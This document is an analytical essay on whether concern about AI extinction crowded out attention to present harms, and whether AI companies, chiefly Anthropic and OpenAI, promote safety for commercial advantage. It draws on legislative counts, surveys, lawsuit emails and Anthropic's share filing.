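Nobody appears to have counted congressional hearings on AI by type of harm before and after 2023. The closest study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), covers one series, the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. At least ten of the witnesses came wholly or partly from the technology industry.

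Judging by their titles, two of the hearings were about present harms, one to journalism and one from election deepfakes. Three were about rules for AI in general, and the last was about what insiders at AI companies had seen. The list doesn't suggest an obsession with extinction. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, was also the senator whose Horizon fellow had come from OpenAI.

Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for ideas that witnesses and senators shared, but did not count how often each harm came up. Three ideas stood out: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must stay ahead of China. Leach agrees with the critics that the hearings sidelined present harms, but blames these three ideas rather than talk of extinction. Altman spoke of curing cancer and Blumenthal of stopping climate change, and a biased algorithm can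 seem like a minor problem next to such promises.

This is a serious alternative to the usual explanation, and it also applies to people worried about extinction. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, but dismissed a pause in development because "I don't think it's going to happen". The belief that nobody can stop AI therefore worked against the movement's most ambitious request as well as stricter rules on present harms. However, one researcher's choice of themes is open to dispute, and Leach was looking for industry influence.

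### Laws and other federal documents

There are better counts of laws, most of which rely on AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The observatory is part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of Good Ventures' largest grantees, but anyone can check the documents.

ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 enactments between January 2020 and March 2025. It counts sections of a large act separately, and most of the 147 come from the annual defence acts. Congress mainly ordered studies, funded research and training, and brought people together to talk. It rarely set requirements for AI systems. The harms it addressed most often were to health or safety, rights or liberties, and infrastructure. Congress therefore didn't pass many strict laws on extinction, though concern about extinction could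 still have crowded out strict laws on discrimination in other ways.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful count. It records which of 24 risks were addressed in each of 684 federal documents from AGORA, dated January 2020 to January 2026 and including bills that never passed. A brief mention counted as covering a risk. Good coverage required specific measures, usually set out in a paragraph or more. The table shows eight of the risks, and one document can appear in several rows.

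| Risk | Documents covering it | Share of all 684 | Covering it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
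| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

The danger most closely associated with effective altruism, AI that pursues its own goals, is near the bottom of the table. Federal documents covered discrimination more than twice as often, fraud four times as often and privacy almost five times as often. Critics are right that the federal government has neglected jobs, but it has paid about as little attention to AI that pursues its own goals. The rows on dangerous capabilities and weapons are harder to interpret, because defence officials would care about both even if effective altruism had never existed.

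These figures have several weaknesses. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents, and researchers had tested several models against human reviewers on only six documents beforehand. MIT, which hosts the larger project, warns that the model sometimes counted a document as covering a risk when it only contained language about governance. AGORA also leaves out general laws, such as those against housing discrimination, so it understates what the government does about present harms.

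The main problem is that Hung and colleagues pool six years of documents, so their totals can't show whether attention shifted after the warnings of 2023. The documents are dated, so it would be easy to split them at March 2023, when the pause letter appeared. The result would still need careful interpretation, because ChatGPT caused a surge in documents of every kind. Discrimination's share could fall even if the number of documents about it doubled.

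Outside the United States the counts are cruder. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 laws, standards and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and social risks scored close to zero. The companies' own policies had the best coverage of risks from the most advanced models. This fits the claim about distracting regulators fairly well, since companies would be writing voluntary rules about future dangers while nobody wrote binding ones about jobs. But one person's scores are weak evidence, and they can't show that the voluntary rules caused the lack of binding ones.

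### News, research and money

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described at least one harm from AI. An article could count under several headings.

| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as economic damage and political deception | 50.6% |
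| Legal and rights-related harm, such as privacy loss and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Harm to thinking, emotions and human relationships | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. With these results, it is hard to argue that existential risk dominated the news over the whole period. It may still have dominated a few important weeks in the spring of 2023, when governments were deciding what to do, but the published totals don't separate those weeks from the rest. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 12.

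The coding was also rough. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 descriptions of harm by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o put 14.6% of the same descriptions in a plainly wrong category. The researchers therefore dropped six of their twelve categories, including concentration of power. Paywalls and dead links had already prevented them from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they tried to collect, which probably excluded many of the newspapers that officials read.

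Chalkidis and Søgaard matched keywords in titles and abstracts and found that conference papers on AI safety, broadly defined, rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Discrimination and hate speech remained one of the two main subjects throughout. They were also a leading concern in company documents from the beginning, while cyberattacks and weapons gained ground in the last two years. Researchers and companies therefore added subjects without abandoning discrimination, but they did so while the whole field was growing very fast. A Senate committee can't triple its hearings in the same way, so new subjects may displace old ones there.

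Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of research funding by type of harm. Individual grants suggest that donors concerned with present harms did not cut their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on present harms, without saying over how many years. Some of these donors may have been responding to the alarm about extinction by funding work on other dangers. Government research funding may have followed a different pattern.

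Researchers can't compare the agendas of AI safety institutes before and after 2023, because governments only began creating the institutes that year. Britain's institute has said it won't focus on bias. This would count as displacement if its money or staff would otherwise have gone to a body that worked on bias, and finding out would require the government's budget records.

### What experts and voters fear most

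If governments do concentrate on catastrophe, they might only be reflecting what people consider most serious. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts rated 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. Voters rated the risks overall as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and they wanted slower AI development.

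The risk people rank as gravest therefore depends on the question they are asked. They put present harms first when ranking by likelihood and existential risks first when ranking by impact. Effective altruists multiply likelihood by impact, which gives great weight to an unlikely disaster, while their critics tend to start from what is already happening. In the Zurich experiments, participants rated the impact of existential risks and present harms about the same, so the ranking by impact also changes with the wording and the sample.

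Experts are divided on catastrophic AI risks, and some think the risks both deserve concern and are overstated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience in AI. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest.

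Neither expert sample is representative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 conference paper authors to get a sample of 120, and some of the team worked at organisations that study existential risk. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers were recruited from a fellowship Field belonged to. In both surveys, people with strong opinions about catastrophe may have been more likely to answer. All of this work predates the break-in at Hugging Face, so opinions have probably changed since.

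Expert opinion can also show where governments have paid too little attention. Hung and colleagues compared their documents with a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each part of the economy was to each risk. The median expert gave finance and insurance the highest possible score on 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the federal documents about fraud and manipulation mentioned finance. Some of this gap doesn't reflect inattention, because general banking law already covers a lot of fraud. The rest could reflect lobbying by banks, a lack of expertise or preoccupation with other risks, but we can't determine which from the counts.

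### How to test for displacement

The fellowships offer a way to study displacement inside a government, because they put people with an interest in AI risk into some offices and not others. A researcher could record how many bills, hearings and letters each office devoted to present harms before a fellow arrived and after, and do the same for offices without a fellow. The estimated effect of the fellow would be

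(change in offices with a fellow) − (change in offices without one).

Suppose offices with a fellow went from two bills on present harms to three, while the others went from two to five. A simple count would suggest that nothing was displaced, because the first group's number rose. But the estimated effect is 1 − 3 = −2, meaning each fellow would have led to two fewer bills on present harms. Growth in attention to both kinds of harm therefore doesn't rule out displacement.

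The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the fellows. That is doubtful, because senators who ask for an AI fellow are often already planning AI legislation. The best comparison is again with offices that lost a fellow to another office. The researcher should also check that the two groups followed similar trends for several years beforehand.

Timing is another difficulty. The first fellows arrived in 2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, which changed every committee's chair and priorities. Later classes of fellows help because they started in different years. Whole committees would be harder to compare than individual offices because there are few committees and their work differs greatly, as with Commerce and Agriculture.

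Even a study of individual offices would have a small sample. If the change in bills typically varied by about two from one office to the next, comparing the roughly 15 offices that have had Horizon fellows with 15 that haven't would reliably detect only effects of about two bills per office or more. It would miss the effect of a fellow who displaced one bill every other year. Counting memos, meetings and staff hours would give more data, but Congress doesn't publish those records.

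Offices also influence one another. Three senators with fellows led the Senate's AI work together under Schumer, so their priorities could have spread to colleagues without fellows. That would make the two groups look more alike and hide some of the effect. The people coding the bills would need to work without knowing which office each came from, and would need a rule for measures that serve both purposes, such as whistleblower protection.

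The study would also miss anything that affected every office equally. If the statement on extinction that company heads signed in May 2023 changed the whole Senate's priorities, offices with and without fellows would have changed equally, and the estimate would be zero. A comparison between countries might detect such a shift, but it would be even harder to trust because countries differ in so many other ways.

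## Documents and conduct that bear on motive

The last step in the accusation is that somebody intends the companies to benefit. Direct evidence would be a private message in which an executive or donor admits the aim, or an instruction from a company to a group that its backers fund. Without such evidence, we have to infer motive from conduct, because some actions make sense only if the person cares mainly about money, or only if they care about something else.

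An act is evidence of a company's motive only to the extent that a sincere company and a cynical one would behave differently. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and that a sincere company would turn down a certain contract half the time and a cynical one a tenth of the time. If the company turns it down, the odds that it is sincere rise to five to one. A speech about extinction that either company would be equally likely to give doesn't change the odds.

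### The emails in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case has made many of the founders' private messages public, including some that embarrass them.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He added that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". The laboratory had nothing to sell and its rival was one of the largest companies in the world, which weakens the case a critic could make that this was an early plan to profit from regulation. Altman was also saying similar things in public. In a blog post that February he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in a second post he asked governments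 to regulate it.

An email from January 2016 bears more directly on open models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, was responding to an essay by Scott Alexander on whether publishing AI research might help someone careless build a dangerous system. Sutskever told the other founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought sharing everything was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup."

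The founders therefore discussed a safety reason for closing their models in private, when they had no regulator to persuade. They were also content to let recruits believe in a commitment to openness that they expected to abandon. Neither fact shows that they planned to stop other developers from publishing their own models.

By September 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Musk (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks). They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" If two people who worked with Altman every day couldn't tell what he wanted, outsiders should be cautious about inferring it from his speeches. Brockman's private journal from that autumn includes the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"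 He thought about getting rich, but he could also have feared AI.

In his federal complaint, Musk alleges that Altman preyed on his fear of AI's existential dangers to obtain his support. By this account, Altman talked about extinction to raise money from a rich donor, years before such talk could have influenced regulators.

Nobody describes a plan to use fear of extinction against competitors or against laws on present harms in any of the widely reported messages. This is fairly informative about OpenAI, because Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for proof that the founders didn't believe their own warnings, and they obtained material as private as a journal. It is much less informative about Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, because Musk wasn't suing them and nobody has published a comparable collection of their internal messages.

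Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that after OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He remembered Helen Toner, the director who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, as the most supportive. The merger didn't happen, but it would have been an enormous gain for Anthropic, and the episode shows how much belonging to the same circle could matter in a crisis. However, this is one participant's memory of a chaotic weekend two years earlier, and a director might have favoured the merger because she thought Anthropic would be more careful with the technology, without wanting to enrich anyone.

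### OpenAI's search for hidden funders

In 2025 OpenAI used the same lawsuit to look for evidence of a plot against it. Particle News reported that at least seven non-profits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI demanding donor information and every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit, and the other had only filed a brief supporting Musk's side.

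OpenAI suspected that competitors were paying advocacy groups to obstruct it. This resembles the claim that safety groups help AI companies hinder competitors, except that the alleged victim is a frontier developer and the groups supposedly work for its rivals. The suspicion wasn't absurd, since Musk runs a competing AI company and Meta had asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them", The Decoder reports. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that its critics "just, like, actually care about this".

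The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation deny that Musk funded them, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that he did. Effective altruist donors' grants were mostly public already, so a search for money from rivals would not have settled the charge against those donors. It might have revealed instructions from a donor to a group, but none seem to have emerged.

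The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Some groups reported that insurers refused to cover them after the subpoenas. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas part of preserving evidence and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only sent comments about harmonising it with other standards. Even if we accept his explanation, a company that relied on safety groups to promote rules in its interest would be unlikely to treat them this way. This conduct is strong evidence against a scheme that includes both OpenAI and Encode, but it has no bearing on one that involves only Anthropic.

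### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Companies selling shares to the public have to describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue them for leaving out something important. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) collects passages on regulation from Anthropic's October filing. Anthropic warns that the rules it has advocated could increase its compliance costs, restrict its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also warns that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors".

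These passages are only weak evidence against the competitor version, even though they describe regulation as a burden on Anthropic. Lawyers write this part of a filing to protect the company, so they list nearly everything that could go wrong. Investors are far more likely to sue over a danger the company hid than over a possible advantage it failed to mention. A company that privately expected regulation to ruin its rivals could have written the same warnings.

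Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its views could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It listed a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. It still expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out about AI policy. If Anthropic's advocacy is a strategy to make money out of government, it has hurt the company so far, though a company might accept several bad years in exchange for a favourable law.

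The filing also fits poorly with the claim that companies advertise the danger to make their products look powerful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. If fear of extinction helped sell shares, Anthropic would have had an obvious reason to emphasize it in the filing. But Mowshowitz also found that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. Dario Amodei had been warning about this process and asking for the whole industry to slow it down.

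### Executives who dismiss the danger

Amodei and Altman were both discussing the risks of AI years before they had companies to protect, so it is very unlikely that either invented the fear to defend his profits. This doesn't show that they use the fear honestly now.

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, though we would expect more of them to warn of extinction if doing so were simply good business. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which profits from every company's AI spending, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

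Zuckerberg seems to have seen Musk's warnings about AI as a commercial threat. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down the warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. He apparently expected talk of catastrophe to bring regulation rather than distract from it.

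This is good evidence against a strategy shared by the whole technology industry, but weaker evidence about the frontier developers, whose interests differ from Meta's. Microsoft and Amazon also own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could benefit from warnings they don't make themselves.

Altman's record doesn't clearly point to a single motive either. In June 2015 he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In September 2024, when OpenAI was far more valuable, he published an essay on the coming age of intelligence in which he didn't mention extinction and named disruption to jobs as the only specific drawback. Two years later he was calling for a slowdown. Someone using fear to attract investors would probably not have stopped while raising billions of dollars. Altman may have changed his mind or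 told each audience what suited him.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's clearest promise to put safety before profit was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It committed the company to pausing the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally.

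Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new policy as an explicit statement that the company will keep up with competitors even if a release would be unsafe. Anthropic's firmer commitments apply only if it is ahead of its competitors, and he notes that it could change those too.

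This is the argument that somebody will build it anyway, and it isn't obviously dishonest. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026, the models had come much closer to the level at which a pause might be necessary, and a pause had become far more expensive. Because the promise lasted only until keeping it became expensive, it is poor evidence that Anthropic was willing to sacrifice profit.

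The law may also have given Anthropic a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety plan, so even a well-meaning company has a reason to commit to less in that plan, and its lawyers will advise it to. Calvin has criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally.

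A sincere company and a cynical one might therefore both have dropped the promise. Knowing whether Anthropic would stop if its competitors did would help only a little in judging its motives, because a slowdown that covers everyone could raise every frontier developer's profits. Stopping alone would have been a much better test, but Anthropic has now said it won't commit to that.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says that from its first version the policy paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing chatbots. According to a report republished by the institute, she thinks Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The report also says people have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government. Khlaaf's criticism applies the distraction claim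 to a company's own rules rather than to a government's. It is a reasonable criticism of the policy's scope, although Anthropic has separate usage rules against fraud, and the narrow scope doesn't by itself show the company's motive.

Some employees have also reached harsh conclusions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety. He knew the work firsthand and gave up his job to say this. But his complaint is about the companies' research priorities, and a company can race recklessly without planning to manipulate regulators.

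### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The signers conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

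Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, gives the center's three main grounds: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 and its own federal draft support the last charge.

The signers hold opposing views on AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both fear human extinction, while Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signers include Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,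 2026).

People who disagree this much probably don't share a motive, which makes the statement harder to dismiss as a factional attack. Their disagreement also limits how much their agreement means. Verdon and Soares can both object to "self-serving regulation" even though Verdon wants almost no rules and Soares wants to stop frontier development.

The organiser matters more than the signers in judging intent. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic, funded the Center for AI Safety. One of the network's best-known grantees called Anthropic unsafe just before a sale that raised more than $81 billion, which would be unlikely if the network existed to protect the company.

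But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a token salary and no shares. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, also signed. Neither fact shows that they are insincere, but anyone who counts friendships and past jobs as evidence against Anthropic's allies should count these ties too.

### Amodei's defence

Amodei had answered most of the same charges a month earlier, in a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin had asked how Anthropic could want to slow down and still sign deals for $500 billion of computing power and spend heavily on automating AI research. He also objected to the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei said the spending was ordinary business and predated the calls for a slowdown. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility,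 and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including the draft bill.

He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, and acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. The table gives some of these possible motives for the clearest examples.

| What Anthropic did | What it gave up | A possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
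| Supported SB 53 | Goodwill in Washington | Competitors without safety plans had more work to do |
| Delayed the release of Mythos | Sales | Publicity, and time to find enough computing power |
| Blocked many questions about biology | Customers doing legitimate research | Less risk of lawsuits and scandal |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude | Government business | Appeal to staff and customers who dislike military work |
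| Supported limits on chip exports and refused sales to Chinese-owned companies | Chinese revenue | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund | About $70 billion at the offering price | A better reputation before the share sale |

Some of these explanations are much better than others. Limits on chip exports would help Anthropic against Chinese developers, so its support for them is almost no evidence of sacrifice. It is hard to believe that a better reputation was worth $70 billion to a company whose shares investors were already eager to buy. The dispute with the Pentagon is also hard to explain as a commercial decision, because Anthropic couldn't have known that it would gain more from sympathetic customers than it would lose from an angry government. That dispute was partly about using AI for mass surveillance, a subject a company would avoid if it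 wanted to keep attention away from present harms.

Together, these acts make it unlikely that Anthropic cares only about money. They don't show how it behaves when safety and profit conflict and its place at the frontier could be at stake. Amodei wrote that Anthropic can improve the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier than from behind it. By that reasoning, almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead is good for safety, including more computing power, faster research and a federal law that suits it. Hendrycks described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

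### Sincere belief and commercial gain

Hendrycks is accusing Anthropic of self-deception, which is probably more common than a plot. A founder may start with an honest fear and then face dozens of decisions in which the evidence is unclear. Each decision can seem reasonable on its own even if the founder resolves most of them in the company's favour. The founder's private emails would still be sincere. Cultural capture could have the same effect on the officials who listen to the company.

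Kayser-Bril, who also doubts that there was a plot, compares the extinction story to Musk's earlier promotion of the hyperloop, a high-speed transport system that existed only in theory. Musk promoted it to undermine California's plan for a high-speed railway. California kept building the railway, so the tactic worked less well than Kayser-Bril suggests. Musk's signing of the letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023 is more telling, because he had registered xAI as a company about two weeks earlier. A pause would have given xAI time to catch up with OpenAI.

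But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, and he later supported SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI's largest models. He may well have both feared the technology and wanted to overtake OpenAI. Kayser-Bril's broader point about the letter is that none of the executives who signed it paused their own work. That doesn't show they were insincere either, because they had asked everyone to stop together, and someone can want that without being willing to stop alone.

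Regulatory capture doesn't require bad faith, so proof of sincerity doesn't clear the companies of it. Such proof does undermine accusations of a deliberate strategy, like Sacks's, which depend on evidence of what people at Anthropic intended. More of that evidence may now become available. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and state law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and similar records. If investors sue over what Anthropic told them about regulation, their lawyers could also request the emails behind it.
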